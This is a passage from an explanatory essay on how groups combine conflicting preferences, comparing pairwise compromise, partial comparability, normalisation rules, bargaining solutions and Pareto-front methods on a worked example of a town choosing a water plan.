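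In the example, though, the logarithmic rule does not give a single answer. The sets 200/2/400, 150/2/300 and 200/1.5/300 all have the same score, as do infinitely many others. The product of the first two medians is 400, but the third median is 300, so the group has to remove a factor of 4/3. It can lower the first figure, lower the second, raise the third or combine these changes, and the score is the same however it divides the factor among them. The rule therefore measures the size of the contradiction but does not determine which median to change. Geometric means divide the factor evenly here, giving about 182, 1.82 and 330, which is one of the tied sets. They are always consistent with each other when each voter is consistent, but one voter with an extreme claim can move them as far as she likes.

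Conitzer and colleagues also defend distance-based rules statistically. If there were one true set of trade-offs and voters reported it with random errors of a certain form, the rule would find the set that made their reports most probable. This is a weak argument for a case like the town's, and they say at the start of the paper that an objective answer probably doesn't exist. The case for the logarithmic rule rests instead on the units. They leave open whether voters can gain by misreporting when there are three or more activities, so the median's resistance to exaggeration may not carry over.

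### Agreeing in pairs

People can negotiate in pairs instead of feeding statements into a formula. Baucells and Sarin (2002), in *Group Decisions with Multiple Criteria*, build a group's utility function from compromises between pairs. They rely on the extended Pareto rule: if two subgroups with no members in common each prefer x to y, the combined group must also prefer x to y. For instance, if a committee of five is made up of a pair and a trio that both prefer x to y, the committee must prefer x too.

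Take two people, i and j, who agree on the best and worst outcomes, and give those outcomes utilities of 1 and 0. The pair's utility must then be a weighted average of theirs:

u_ij = α u_i + (1 − α) u_j

To find α, they choose some outcome that they value differently. Each of them finds its utility by comparing it with lotteries, as in the holiday example, and they get p_i and p_j. They negotiate a joint figure, p_ij, somewhere between the two. Putting these three numbers into the equation and solving for α gives

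α = (p_j − p_ij) / (p_j − p_i)

The closer the compromise is to person i's figure, the larger her share.

This one compromise determines all the others. In Baucells and Sarin's example, two people compare sums of money from $0 to $1,000. Person 1 gives $200 a utility of 0.20 and $500 a utility of 0.50, while person 2 gives them 0.40 and 0.75. They agree on 0.55 for $500, so α = (0.75 − 0.55)/(0.75 − 0.50) = 0.8. The pair's utility for $200 must then be 0.8 × 0.20 + 0.2 × 0.40 = 0.24. Suppose they instead settle on 0.32, which is also between their two figures and looks just as reasonable. Two lotteries show what goes wrong.

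| Lottery | Person 1 | Person 2 | Pair, with $200 at 0.32 | Pair, with $200 at 0.24 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 60% chance of $500, otherwise $0 | 0.30 | 0.45 | 0.33 | 0.33 |
| 75% chance of $200, 12% chance of $1,000, otherwise $0 | 0.27 | 0.42 | 0.36 | 0.30 |

Both people prefer the first lottery, but if they set the shared utility of $200 at 0.32, they would choose the second as a pair. They gave person 1 most of the influence over the utility of $500, so they cannot consistently give person 2 more influence over the utility of $200.

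For a larger group, each agreement works like an exchange rate between two people's utilities. If one unit of person 2's utility counts as much as 1.5 units of person 1's, and one unit of person 3's as much as 2 units of person 2's, then one unit of person 3's must count as much as 3 units of person 1's. Baucells and Sarin compare this to currency markets, where traders could profit by exchanging money through several currencies and back to the first if the rates did not multiply in this way.

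The extended Pareto rule forces the rates to multiply. If the three utility functions are the corners of a triangle, the agreement between 1 and 2 is a point on one side, and the agreement between 2 and 3 is a point on another. The group's utility has to lie on the line from the first point to corner 3, because the group consists of the pair {1, 2} and person 3. It also has to lie on the line from the second point to corner 1. The two lines cross at a single point, which is the group's utility function. The same reasoning extends to n people, who need only n − 1 agreements as long as the agreements link everyone. A council of 20 has 190 possible pairs but needs only 19 agreements. Baucells and Shapley (2008) proved the underlying theorem in *Multiperson utility*.

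People who find lotteries awkward can compromise on the weight of a single objective instead, if they accept the same scores. The formula is the same, with objective weights in place of the utilities. In Baucells and Sarin's example with four people and three objectives, persons 1 and 2 settle on a weight of 0.22 for the first objective, persons 1 and 3 settle on 0.12 for the same objective, and persons 3 and 4 settle on 0.25 for the third.

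| | Objective 1 | Objective 2 | Objective 3 | Resulting person weight |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Person 1 | 0.1 | 0.3 | 0.6 | 1 |
| Person 2 | 0.3 | 0.4 | 0.3 | 1.5 |
| Person 3 | 0.2 | 0.4 | 0.4 | 0.25 |
| Person 4 | 0.2 | 0.6 | 0.2 | 0.75 |
| Group | 0.214 | 0.414 | 0.371 | |

The figure of 0.22 is 0.12 away from person 1's weight and 0.08 away from person 2's, so person 2 counts 1.5 times as much as person 1 (0.12/0.08). The same calculation gives the other person weights.

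Person 3 gave way in both negotiations and ends up with about 7 per cent of the total weight. Person 4 did well against person 3 and has three times person 3's weight, but still has less than person 1, with whom person 4 never negotiated. The weights therefore reflect who yielded to whom, and a stubborn negotiator gains influence even over people they didn't negotiate with. If pairs split the difference, people also have a reason to exaggerate again, since each gains by opening with a more extreme figure. Baucells and Sarin call it an empirical question whether the choice of pairs systematically affects the result. They advise people to negotiate more points than they need, look at the ranking that follows, and go back to the original compromise if someone has given up more than they realised.

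The method also works when people disagree about the scores. Baucells and Sarin treat each person as several imaginary people, one for each objective. Two people with two objectives make four imaginary people, who need three links. Each real person already supplies one link, because she knows how she trades one objective against the other, so the two have to negotiate only the third. As a result, whoever cares more about an objective has more influence on how the group scores it. If businesses and anglers counted equally but disagreed about how to score the river, anglers would have 73 per cent of the influence over the river scale, because their river weight is 0.8 and the businesses' is 0.3.

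The theorem assumes that every pair, even one that never negotiates, can reach a compromise strictly between its two positions. That is a strong assumption for many disputes over water, where two parties refuse to compromise. *Coalition preferences with individual prospects* (Baucells and Samet, 2018) replaces pairs with committees of any size. If each committee has agreed on a complete ranking, and overlapping membership links all the committees, then the whole group has a complete ranking too. However, for each member there must be two prospects between which she has a preference and everyone else is indifferent. This is impossible when people share the same scores, differ only in their weights, and outnumber the objectives.

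The pairwise version has a milder condition of the same kind, which the town doesn't meet. Baucells and Sarin require that no person's utility function is a mixture of two others'. But the residents' weights mix the businesses' and the anglers' in a ratio of 70 to 30, and with only two objectives some such relation always holds. The three sets of weights lie on a line instead of forming a triangle, so the two lines that should cross coincide. Suppose businesses and residents agree on a weight of 0.6 for saving, and residents and anglers agree on 0.4. The town's weight must then be between 0.6 and the anglers' 0.2, and also between 0.4 and the businesses' 0.7, so any weight between 0.4 and 0.6 is allowed. Multiplying the exchange rates would give 0.47, but the extended Pareto rule doesn't require that value.

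### Agreeing on a range

The town may need only a range of weights. Sen (1970), in *Interpersonal Aggregation and Partial Comparability*, observed that economists treated people's welfare as either fully comparable or not comparable at all, although everyday judgments fall between the two. Pivato (2010), in *Approximate interpersonal comparisons of well-being*, recalls Sen's question about whether Nero gained more from the burning of Rome than all the other Romans lost, which people can answer without an exact scale of welfare.

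Sen's partial comparability allows many sets of person weights instead of just one. Option X ranks above option Y if X has the higher weighted sum under every admissible set. If X has the higher sum under some sets and Y under others, the group leaves them unranked. As in Danan and colleagues' model, the ranking gets more complete as the group narrows the range of admissible weights.

Even a loose agreement on weights can rule out options. Suppose we use the totals in the town's table as a common scale, and the groups agree only that none of them should count more than twice as much as another. The town's weight on saving is then between about 0.41 and 0.54. A is best only if that weight is above 0.64, and E only if it is below a third, so this agreement rules out both.

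The same test works directly on objective weights. Suppose everyone accepts that saving should have a weight between 0.4 and 0.6. A plan's total changes linearly with that weight, so comparing plans at the two ends of the range is enough.

| Plan | Total with 0.4 on saving | Total with 0.6 on saving |
|---|---|---|
| A | 42 | 58 |
| B | 55 | 60 |
| C | 53 | 52 |
| D | 63 | 52 |
| E | 61 | 44 |
| F | 40 | 40 |

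B beats A, C and F at both ends of the weight range, and D beats E at both ends. B and D each win at one end, so the town has narrowed the five plans on the front to these two without settling on a weight.

But businesses, who want 0.7, had to accept a ceiling of 0.6, and anglers, who want 0.2, had to accept a floor of 0.4. If the town instead admits every weight that some group holds, the range runs from 0.2 to 0.7 and rules out none of the five plans. Even C remains, though it is not the best plan for any weight. B beats C only when the weight on saving is above a third, and D beats C only when it is below 0.6, so neither beats C across the whole range. A range therefore helps only if some people accept limits that exclude their own view, but that is still easier than accepting somebody else's exact number.

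The group could also use a formula to set the limits. Conitzer and colleagues mention a 2011 proposal by Farfel and Conitzer for voters who would rather state an interval than a number. The group takes the median of the lower ends and the median of the upper ends. If businesses say 0.6 to 0.8, residents 0.45 to 0.6 and anglers 0.1 to 0.3, the result is 0.45 to 0.6, which again leaves B and D.

A group can also start from the options and ask how much agreement each comparison needs. Blackorby (1975), in *Degrees of Cardinality and Aggregate Partial Orderings*, followed up Sen's idea by characterising the least interpersonal comparison needed to rank two given options. A similar calculation works for the town's objective weights. To put B above A, people need only agree that saving should have a weight below 0.64. To choose between B and D, they need only agree whether its weight should be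 above or below 0.5. A resident who gives saving a weight of 0.55 and a business owner who gives it 0.7 would therefore make the same choice between B and D.

### How much a range can rule out

Pivato (2009), in *Social choice with approximate interpersonal comparisons of well-being*, shows that even very weak comparisons between people can select "relatively small subsets of the Pareto frontier". In one of his examples, the front for two people is a smooth curve, with one person's utility on each axis. The slope at each point is the rate at which one person loses utility as the other gains it. If the two people agree on upper and lower limits for their relative weights, only points where the slope is within those limits remain.

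How much of the front this removes depends on the front's shape. If the front is a quarter of a circle, and neither person may count more than twice as much as the other, about 41 per cent of the curve remains. If the front is nearly a straight line, its slope hardly changes, so the same agreement might keep nearly all of it or leave only an end point. The town's front bends enough for a range of 0.4 to 0.6 to be useful. A group would gain little from agreeing on a range if its options all traded saving for river at about the same rate and that rate fell inside the range.

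Some comparisons don't need numbers. Pivato adapts an example of Harsanyi's in which someone has a spare ticket to a Chopin concert. Isolde, a pianist, has complained for months about not getting one, while Jack merely prefers any concert to an evening at home. Isolde would be worse off than Jack if neither had a ticket, and better off than him if both did. Giving the ticket to Isolde is therefore better, because the worse-off person (Jack without a ticket) is better off than the worse-off person would be if Jack got it (Isolde without one), and the better-off person (Isolde with a ticket) is better off than Jack would be with one.

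This method has to match each loser with a different winner whose gain clearly outweighs the loss, so it can fail to rank two situations even when the choice looks easy. For example, if 51 per cent of a population each gave up a trivial sum so that the destitute other 49 per cent could each gain a large one, there would be too few winners to match with the losers. Weighted sums with a range of weights can rank the two situations if the range is not too wide.

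Pivato also describes a jury whose members each make their own comparisons of well-being, with society adopting only those on which all of them agree. If a two-thirds majority were enough, the comparisons could form a cycle, as they can under majority voting, so partial rankings of this kind require unanimity.

### Recent work on incomplete rankings

*Separable social welfare evaluation without completeness* (Miyagishima and Yoshida, 2026) studies groups that disagree about how much inequality matters, as countries may when they negotiate over climate policy or a pandemic. It uses a set of functions that each convert a person's utility into a contribution to the group's total. Under every function, a given gain counts at least as much when it goes to someone worse off, but the functions differ in how much extra weight they give it. One option ranks above another only if its total is higher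 under every function in the set, so some pairs of options may be left unranked.

If the town treats its three groups' totals as comparable and allows every function of this kind, B beats A and F, and D beats E, however much people dislike inequality. That leaves B, C and D. D has the largest sum, at 175.25, while C has the highest total for its worst-off group, at 51.5, compared with 50 for B and 46.5 for D. Someone who cares enough about inequality would choose C, even though no weighted sum of the scores ranks it first. A range of objective weights can therefore rule out different plans than a range of attitudes to inequality, and a group that disagrees about both should check which range it is narrowing.

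Members may also be undecided. *Agreement with reservation of judgment under risk* (2026) adds a condition to the model in which each person has a set of utility functions: if nobody in the group can compare two lotteries, the group must not rank them either. It follows that any selection of utility functions from the members' sets must have a matching combination in the group's set. In effect, the group cannot become decisive by ignoring some of its members' doubts. If all three groups in the town were unsure whether B or D was better, a facilitator who announced that the town preferred D would be adding her own judgment.

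The agreed range leaves the town with B and D, and eventually it has to build something. Burone and Decancq (2026), in *Incomplete Preferences, Well-Being Measurement, and the Identification of the Worst-Off*, argue that when preferences are incomplete, measures of well-being are intervals, and any procedure for turning those intervals into a complete ranking involves a normative choice. A range of weights raises the same difficulty. Taking the midpoint is a normative choice because it treats both ends of the range as deserving equal respect. It also wouldn't decide between the town's two options, because with a weight of 0.5 on saving, B and D both score 57.5.

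## Rules that set the weights when the group cannot agree

The talks narrowed the town's options to B and D but did not produce a weight that everyone accepts. The town could instead use a formula to choose a plan from each group's utilities. Economists have proposed many such formulas, and for this town they give three different answers. To compare the formulas, we assume that the groups' totals in the first table are utilities.

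The simplest formula, which adds the totals, gives D, but that result depends on the arbitrary unit of each group's scale. The other formulas are meant to remove that dependence.

### Setting everyone's best and worst to 1 and 0

Range normalisation rescales each person's utilities so that their best option gets 1 and their worst gets 0. For any option,

rescaled utility = (utility − worst) / (best − worst)

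Relative utilitarianism is the rule that adds up these rescaled utilities and picks the option with the highest sum.

| Plan | Businesses | Residents | Anglers | Sum |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 1 | 0.75 | 0 | 1.75 |
| B | 0.89 | 1 | 0.46 | 2.35 |
| C | 0.52 | 0.65 | 0.54 | 1.72 |
| D | 0.36 | 0.79 | 0.92 | 2.07 |
| E | 0 | 0.44 | 1 | 1.44 |
| F | 0.15 | 0 | 0.27 | 0.42 |

B now wins. The residents' totals run from 40 to 58.75 and the anglers' from 26 to 78, so rescaling both to the same range makes one residents' point count as much as 2.8 anglers' points.

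Dhillon and Mertens (1999), in *Relative Utilitarianism*, derived this rule from weakened versions of Arrow's axioms. They mainly relax independence, so that the group's ranking can respond to how strongly people feel. They quote the reason behind Sen's result, that strength of preference shows only in comparisons with other options. Sprumont (2013) notes in *On relative egalitarianism* that they also require anonymity, meaning that it makes no difference who holds which preferences.

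Harsanyi's theorem gives a weighted sum but leaves the weights open. Karni and Weymark (2024), in *Impartiality and Relative Utilitarianism*, add one axiom to make the weights equal. They measure strength of preference in probabilities. For anglers, B is as good as a 46 per cent chance of E (and otherwise A), and D is as good as a 92 per cent chance, so the strength of their preference for D over B is 46 percentage points. The axiom, impartiality, requires the group to be indifferent between p and q when one person prefers p to q, another prefers q to p equally strongly, and everybody else is indifferent.

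The proof takes one line. Let the two people have weights w₁ and w₂ on their rescaled utilities, and let d be the amount that the first gains and the second loses when the group moves from q to p. Since the group is indifferent,

w₁d − w₂d = 0

so w₁ = w₂. The same argument works for every pair of people, which makes all the weights equal.

But it needs a suitable p and q for every pair. Karni and Weymark guarantee this by assuming that for each person there are two lotteries between which only that person has a preference. The town doesn't satisfy this assumption. If two of its groups are each indifferent between two lotteries, those lotteries must have the same average saving and the same average river health, so the third group is indifferent as well. The town can still use relative utilitarianism, but this theorem doesn't prove that it must.

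### A plan that nobody wants

Suppose someone proposes plan G, which scores 0 on saving and 30 on the river. G is worse than F on both objectives, and nobody would build it. It becomes every group's worst plan, with totals of 9 for businesses, 13.5 for residents and 24 for anglers. The businesses' range grows from 30.5 to 57 and the residents' from 18.75 to 45.25, while the anglers' hardly changes. Relative utilitarianism now gives D 2.50 and B 2.42, so adding G has changed the winner.

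Karni and Weymark acknowledge that adding an option can reverse the ranking of two others, and they don't claim that their theorem is a compelling reason to use the rule. The town could block G by removing dominated plans before rescaling, but a new plan on the Pareto front could still widen somebody's range. Schlag (2023) defends some sensitivity of this kind, arguing that context matters, and weakens Arrow's restrictions to allow it. That seems reasonable when the new option is a real possibility, but much less so for G, which anyone who wanted D could have invented to get D chosen.

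A commenter on *Combining individual preference utility functions*, a LessWrong post about merging human preferences into one utility function, suggests dividing each person's utilities by how much they would lose on average, compared with their favourite option, if a randomly chosen person dictated the choice. In the town, the random dictator would build A, B or E, so businesses would lose 11.3 points on average, residents 5.1 and anglers 26.7. Dividing each group's utilities by its loss and adding the results gives B the highest total. Including G doesn't change the losses, because G is nobody's favourite, and B still wins. The commenter concedes that the method has discontinuities. For instance, a tiny change in someone's preferences that gives them a new favourite can make other people's scales jump.

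The town also has to decide how many choices one scale should cover. Cotton-Barratt, MacAskill and Ord, in *Statistical normalization methods in interpersonal and intertheoretic comparisons*, distinguish narrow scales, which a group works out afresh for each decision, from broad ones, which cover all the decisions it might face. They write mainly about how a person who is unsure which moral theory is right should weigh the theories, but the mathematics is the same for a group of people. They prove that every narrow scale of this type can lead to cycles, in which the group prefers A to B, B to C, and C to A. This can happen because, when there are only two options, everyone gives one of them 1 and the other 0, so adding up the numbers amounts to a majority vote, and majority votes can produce cycles.

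A broad scale avoids the cycles and lets people care more about some decisions than others. If residents have mild views on water and strong ones on schools, their small range on the water plans stays small. But a broad scale is very hard to use in practice, because the town would have to know how each plan compares with everything else it might ever decide. Cotton-Barratt and colleagues accept this difficulty because they want a standard of correctness rather than a procedure. A council that needs a procedure will probably use a narrow scale.

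### Equal spread instead of equal range

The range depends only on a voter's highest and lowest scores. Suppose one voter scores six plans 100, 100, 100, 0, 0 and 0, and another scores them 100, 55, 52, 48, 45 and 0. Their ranges are equal, but the first voter has a large influence on most choices between two plans, while the second has hardly any unless the choice includes their top or bottom plan.

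Variance normalisation takes every option into account. It divides each person's utilities by their standard deviation, which is the square root of the variance (the average squared distance from that person's mean). The standard deviation is 50 for the first voter and about 29 for the second, so the second voter's views count for about 1.7 times as much as before. In the town, the standard deviations are 11.1 for businesses, 6.0 for residents and 18.1 for anglers. If we also subtract each group's mean, B gets 2.14 and D gets 1.35, so B wins again.

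Cotton-Barratt and colleagues give two arguments for this scale, both of which try to make precise the idea that everyone should have an equal say. The first treats a utility function as a point in space, with one axis for each option. The functions that give every option the same number lie along a diagonal line, and a person with such a function has no influence. A person's say could therefore be measured by how far their function is from the line. With ordinary straight-line distance, this is proportional to the standard deviation. Other ways of measuring distance lead to other scales, including the range, and they admit that straight-line distance isn't obviously the right choice.

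The second argument, from voting theory, is that equal variances give everyone the same expected benefit from a little extra weight. Suppose we know nothing about what the rest of the group wants, and we increase one person's weight slightly. The chance that this switches the group's choice from y to x is proportional to the gap between x and y on that person's scale, and so is the benefit to that person if it does. The expected benefit is therefore proportional to the gap squared, and averaging the squared gaps over all pairs of options gives twice the variance. If we count only the chance of changing the result, and not how much the person benefits, the argument supports equalising the average gap instead.

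I would put more trust in a scale if it changed the answer, but here the choice of scale makes no difference.

B wins on all six scales that Cotton-Barratt and colleagues discuss, because each scale gives the residents' points extra weight for their narrow spread.

None of these scales stops people from exaggerating. If anglers falsely claim that D is worth 1 to them and every other plan is worth 0, D wins under range normalisation by 2.15 to 1.89. D also wins under variance normalisation, by 2.46 to 1.90, even though extreme claims usually increase a person's spread and so shrink their scale. The voting argument depends on the assumption that nobody knows what the others want, but in a small town people often know.

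### Bargaining from the present arrangement

Bargaining theory starts from what happens if the talks fail. In this case the result is F, which gives each group 40. Anglers prefer F to A and businesses prefer F to E, so only B, C and D leave everyone better off than F.

| Plan | Businesses' gain | Residents' gain | Anglers' gain | Product of gains | Smallest relative gain |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
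| B | 22.5 | 18.75 | 10 | 4,219 | 0.29 |
| C | 11.5 | 12.25 | 14 | 1,972 | 0.41 |
| D | 6.5 | 14.75 | 34 | 3,260 | 0.29 |

The mathematician John Nash proposed in 1950 that bargainers should maximise the product of their gains, which is largest here for B. The unit each group uses doesn't affect the ranking. Halving the anglers' numbers halves all three products and leaves their order unchanged, whereas it reversed the order of B and D in the plain sum.

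Rachmilevitch's *Bridging the gap between the Nash and Kalai-Smorodinsky bargaining solutions* lists three axioms that both solutions satisfy. No available outcome may be better for everyone than the chosen one. People in identical positions must get the same utility. The result must not depend on which of the equivalent utility scales each person uses. Nash's fourth axiom is a form of independence, which requires the choice to stay the same if the bargainers lose options they weren't going to choose.

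The two-person case shows how these axioms lead to the product. Each person's utility can be rescaled so that their fallback is 0 and the outcome with the highest product gives them 1. If lotteries are allowed, no possible outcome then has a sum above 2, because some lottery between it and (1, 1) would have a higher product than (1, 1). If every outcome with a sum of up to 2 were possible, the two people would be in identical positions, so they would have to choose (1, 1). The real options are a subset of these outcomes and include (1, 1), so by independence the two people must choose it from the real options too.

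*Other Solutions to Nash's Bargaining Problem* (Kalai and Smorodinsky, 1975) replaces independence with monotonicity, which means roughly that a person shouldn't end up worse off because their options have improved. Nash's solution can violate this. Suppose two people have fallbacks of 0 and can choose among (100, 0), (0, 100), (75, 75) and lotteries over these. Maximizing the product gives (75, 75). If (100, 70) is then added, the second person could get at least as much as before for any amount the first gets. But maximizing the product now gives (100, 70), so the second person drops from 75 to 70.

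Under Kalai and Smorodinsky's solution, both people get the same fraction of the largest gain available to them. In this example, that is 75 per cent before the change and about 77 per cent after it. With a short list of plans and no lotteries, equal fractions are usually impossible, but the town can choose the plan that makes the smallest fraction as large as possible. Among the plans that leave nobody worse off than F, the largest gains are 22.5 for businesses, 18.75 for residents and 34 for anglers. The rule selects C because it gives every group at least 41 per cent of its largest gain, while B gives anglers only 29 per cent and D gives businesses only 29 per cent.

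This rule does not satisfy independence. If D became impossible, the anglers' largest gain would fall from 34 to 14, and B would give them 71 per cent of it. The town would then switch from C to B, even though it was never going to build D. The product would select B whether or not D was possible.

A maximin rule picks the option whose worst-off person does best. Applied to the groups' totals, it selects C. Since F gives every group 40, this is the same as maximising the smallest gain in points. Samet and Kalai (1985), in *Monotonic Solutions to General Cooperative Games*, study a family of rules based on equal gains and prove that these are the only monotonic rules that satisfy some other weak axioms. Their rules explicitly compare utilities between people. Sprumont's relative egalitarianism applies maximin to utilities on the 0-to-1 scale and breaks ties by looking at the next worst-off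 person. It also selects C.

### What lotteries would change

Nash, and Kalai and Smorodinsky, assumed that bargainers can choose lotteries, so the versions above are only discrete approximations. If the town accepts lotteries, C drops out, because every group prefers a coin toss between B and D to C. All three rules then give a lottery between B and D. The chance of B is about 60 per cent when the rule maximises the product of gains, 50 per cent when it maximises the smallest relative gain and 69 per cent when it maximises the lowest total. The last lottery gives every group the same expected total, 57.5.

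The coin toss shows why Kalai and Smorodinsky's solution is hard to extend to three people. The toss gives businesses and anglers about 61 per cent of their largest possible gains but residents 89 per cent, and the town cannot equalise these shares without wasting some of the possible gains. Imai (1983), in *Individual Monotonicity and Lexicographic Maxmin Solution*, therefore drops the demand for equal shares. His solution makes the smallest share as large as possible, then the next smallest, and so on. He proves that only this solution satisfies a set of axioms including efficiency, symmetry and a restricted form of monotonicity.

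A town that prefers the lottery to both B and D is not ranking lotteries by expected utility, so it violates a condition of Harsanyi's theorem. The town could argue that a lottery gives each group a fair chance. But after the coin toss, it has to build one of the two plans, and the losing group may ask for another toss.

### Why the fallback matters

Suppose anglers can delay any plan in court unless all three groups agree to it, and the delay would cut the businesses' fallback from 40 to 20. The plans stay the same, but the product of gains is now 13,290 for D and 7,969 for B, so Nash's solution switches to D. The rule that maximises the smallest relative gain also selects D, where that gain is 62 per cent. The threat of a lawsuit alone moves anglers from 50 to 74 under Nash's solution and from 54 to 74 under the relative-gain rule.

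Bargaining theorists often treat it as sensible that a person with a better fallback should get more. Lahiri (1988), in *Monotonicity with Respect to the Disagreement Point and A New Solution*, calls this intuitive, and Rachmilevitch (2010), in *A characterization of the Kalai–Smorodinsky bargaining solution by disagreement point monotonicity*, uses an axiom of this kind in place of Kalai and Smorodinsky's own monotonicity axiom. The property is hard to dispute as a description of how people bargain, but it is much weaker as a standard of fairness because it rewards whoever can do the most damage. The plain sum and the normalised sums don't use a fallback, so a threat to do such damage can affect them only if it adds an option to the list.

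The town could agree on a fallback that nobody controls, such as letting a randomly chosen group pick the plan. That would give businesses 54.7 on average, residents 53.7 and anglers 51.3. No single plan matches or beats these averages for all three groups. B comes closest, but it gives anglers only 50, so the town would have to use a lottery or accept that at least one group does worse than under the fallback.

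### The comparison inside each rule

Each of these rules compares one person's utility with another's, including the ones that work without any common scale.

| Rule | Plan chosen | What the rule treats as equal across groups |
|---|---|---|
| Plain sum | D | One point on each group's scale |
| Range normalisation | B | The distance from worst plan to best |
| Variance normalisation | B | The spread of utilities across the plans |
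| Nash product | B | A one per cent change in the gain over F |
| Smallest relative gain | C | The same fraction of the largest possible gain |
| Lowest total | C | The same total |

The comparison in Nash's product is the hardest to see because it changes with the outcome. A further point counts more for the group that has gained less. At B, where anglers have gained 10 points and businesses 22.5, a point for anglers counts 2.25 times as much as one for businesses. At D, where anglers have gained 34 and businesses 6.5, a point for businesses counts about five times as much as one for anglers.

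This makes it better than a sum at dividing things up. Suppose two people must share £100, and each wants as much as possible and values every pound equally. Under range normalisation, their utilities sum to 1 for every split, from £50 each to £100 for one of them, so the sum ranks all splits equally. The bargaining rules and maximin all select £50 each, provided both people get nothing if they fail to agree.

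We can also work backwards from a group's choices to how it weighs one person's gains against another's losses. Karni and Weymark describe an approach by Börgers and Choo, who look at cases where one person gains, another loses, and the group and everyone else are indifferent. We can work out the ratio of the two people's weights from the ratio of the gain to the loss. This doesn't show that the group's weights are justified.

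### Equal say and unequal stakes

With a formula, nobody has to judge how much anyone else's feelings matter. A group might also think it unfair for one person with extremely strong preferences to dominate every decision. Following the economist Lionel Robbins, Karni and Weymark treat everyone as having the same capacity for satisfaction, whether or not this is true, and say this is an ethical principle rather than a finding.

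The argument against range normalisation is that some people have more at stake than others. Suppose a newcomer doesn't care about water or bills, but slightly prefers plans with a green pump house. Range normalisation gives the newcomer's best plan 1 and their worst 0, just as it does for an angler whose livelihood depends on the river. If the newcomer stopped caring about the colour, they would have no influence. It is odd for a rule to give a faint preference as much weight as a desperate one, but give indifference none.

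A broad scale would help with the newcomer, who presumably cares more about other decisions, but not with someone who has mild preferences about everything. Supporters of equal treatment can reply that we can't reliably tell such a person from one who merely complains less. That is a good reason to be cautious about claims about how strongly people feel, but the town often has better evidence than complaints, such as how many jobs depend on the river.

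Fleurbaey and Zuber (2021), in *Fair Utilitarianism*, propose a scale that uses this kind of outside information. They consider how to divide income among people who differ in how much they dislike risk. Instead of matching everyone's best and worst outcomes, they match marginal utility, the value of a little more income, at the poverty line. If z is the poverty line and uᵢ′(z) is the slope of person i's utility function there, the group maximises the expected value of

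u₁(x₁)/u₁′(z) + u₂(x₂)/u₂′(z) + … + uₙ(xₙ)/uₙ′(z)

where x₁ to xₙ are people's incomes.

Suppose one person is neutral towards risk, with utility equal to income, and another is cautious, with utility equal to the square root of income. Incomes run from £0 to £100,000, and the poverty line is £10,000. If the cautious person has £20,000 and the neutral person has £5,000, an extra pound is worth about 12 per cent more to the cautious person on the 0-to-1 scale. The rule would therefore oppose a small transfer from the cautious person to the neutral one, although only the neutral one is poor. On Fleurbaey and Zuber's scale, the extra pound is worth 0.71 to the cautious person and 1 to the neutral one, so the transfer is an improvement.

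They prove that, if nobody likes risk, their scale is the only one that respects unanimous preferences and never counts a transfer from someone above the poverty line to someone below it as a loss, provided both stay on their own side of the line. The stronger requirement that no transfer from a richer person to a poorer one count as a loss conflicts with respecting unanimous preferences whenever two people differ in their attitudes to risk.

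A second argument concerns who is better off. On the 0-to-1 scale, the cautious person at £25,000 has a utility of 0.5 and the neutral person has 0.25, so a dislike of risk looks like an advantage. Fleurbaey and Zuber regard it as a burden. They show that a group must match marginal utilities at a particular income if it agrees with them, respects unanimity, and accepts that adding another person with that income makes society neither better nor worse. This result holds even if some people enjoy risk.

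The town cannot use this rule directly because its table has no incomes or poverty line. A rough equivalent would treat a point of saving as worth the same to every group. A point of river health is then worth 0.43 points of saving to businesses, 0.82 to residents and 4 to anglers. D wins with 536, against 528 for E and 446 for B. Anglers gain influence on this scale because they care so little about saving, which might mean that they love the river or just that they can afford higher bills. Fleurbaey and Zuber avoid this ambiguity by comparing people at the same income. To do the same, the town would need to find out what its anglers earn.

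## Computing the Pareto front and non-dominated sorting

The formulas gave the town plan B, C or D, and each formula needed a complete list of plans. With six plans, the front is easy to find by eye. But suppose the engineer builds up a design from 40 yes-or-no decisions, such as whether to reline a particular pipe. There are then about 1.1 trillion designs, and she needs an algorithm that finds the front, or a good sample of it, without scoring every design.

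### Trying many weights

The obvious method is to choose a weight, find the plan with the best weighted total, and repeat with other weights. Suppose the engineer tries eleven weights on saving, from 0 to 1 in steps of 0.1. The four lowest weights give E, 0.4 gives D, 0.5 gives a tie between B and D, 0.6 gives B, and the four highest give A. Eight of the eleven runs return one of the two most extreme plans.

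No run returns C, and smaller steps wouldn't help. An option on the front is supported if it is best for some set of weights, and unsupported otherwise. C is the town's only unsupported plan. On a graph with saving on one axis and river health on the other, plans with equal weighted totals lie on a straight line, and maximising the total means sliding that line outwards to the last plan it touches. C lies 10 river points below the straight line from B to D, so the sliding line always passes C before it reaches at least one of B and D.

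In *Multiobjective Optimization (II)*, a lecture for engineers at MIT, Alfaris lists two problems with weighted sums. Evenly spaced weights often give unevenly spaced solutions, and no choice of weights reaches the parts of a front that curve inwards.

The gap matters only if the group rules out lotteries. All three groups already preferred a coin toss between B and D to C, because the toss averages 50 points of saving and 65 of river health, which dominates C's 50 and 55. In general, for any unsupported option, some mixture of supported options matches or dominates it. *Multi-Objective Multi-Agent Decision Making* (Rădulescu, Mannion and colleagues, 2019), a survey of AI agents that pursue several objectives, reports this result for agents that may choose at random. An engineer who accepts lotteries can therefore use weighted sums alone.

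But an average is only useful to someone who can judge several outcomes together. In the survey's example, commuters choose between an expensive, fast taxi and a cheap, slow train. A commuter with a monthly travel budget can alternate between them and judge the month as a whole, but a good average doesn't help a commuter who must never be late. The town is more like the commuter who must never be late, because it builds only once, so C should stay on its list.

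### Thresholds instead of weights

The epsilon-constraint method finds unsupported options too. It maximises one objective and sets a minimum for each of the others. If the town requires a saving of at least 50, plans A, B and C qualify, and of these C has the healthiest river. Thresholds of 10, 30, 70 and 90 give E, D, B and A, so five runs find the whole front.

This works for a front of any shape. If the engineer sets the threshold at the saving score of any option X on the front, X wins the run, because an option that met the threshold and had a healthier river would dominate X. Conversely, the winner of each run is on the front, as long as the engineer breaks ties on river health by keeping the option that saves more.

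The drawback is that this method needs many runs. With five objectives there are four thresholds to set, and trying ten levels of each takes 10,000 optimisations. Setting a threshold also makes a trade-off, though a less obvious one. If the town requires a saving of 50 instead of 30, it gets C instead of D, which gains 20 points on saving and loses 30 points on the river. Businesses would accept that exchange, but residents and anglers would not.

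Alfaris compares weighted sums with two methods designed to space solutions evenly. Normal boundary intersection draws a line between the extreme solutions and searches outwards at right angles from evenly spaced points along it. The adaptive weighted sum starts with ordinary weights, finds wide gaps between neighbouring solutions, and searches again inside each gap. In the town, only C lies in the gap between B and D, because it is the only plan that saves more than D and leaves the river healthier than B.

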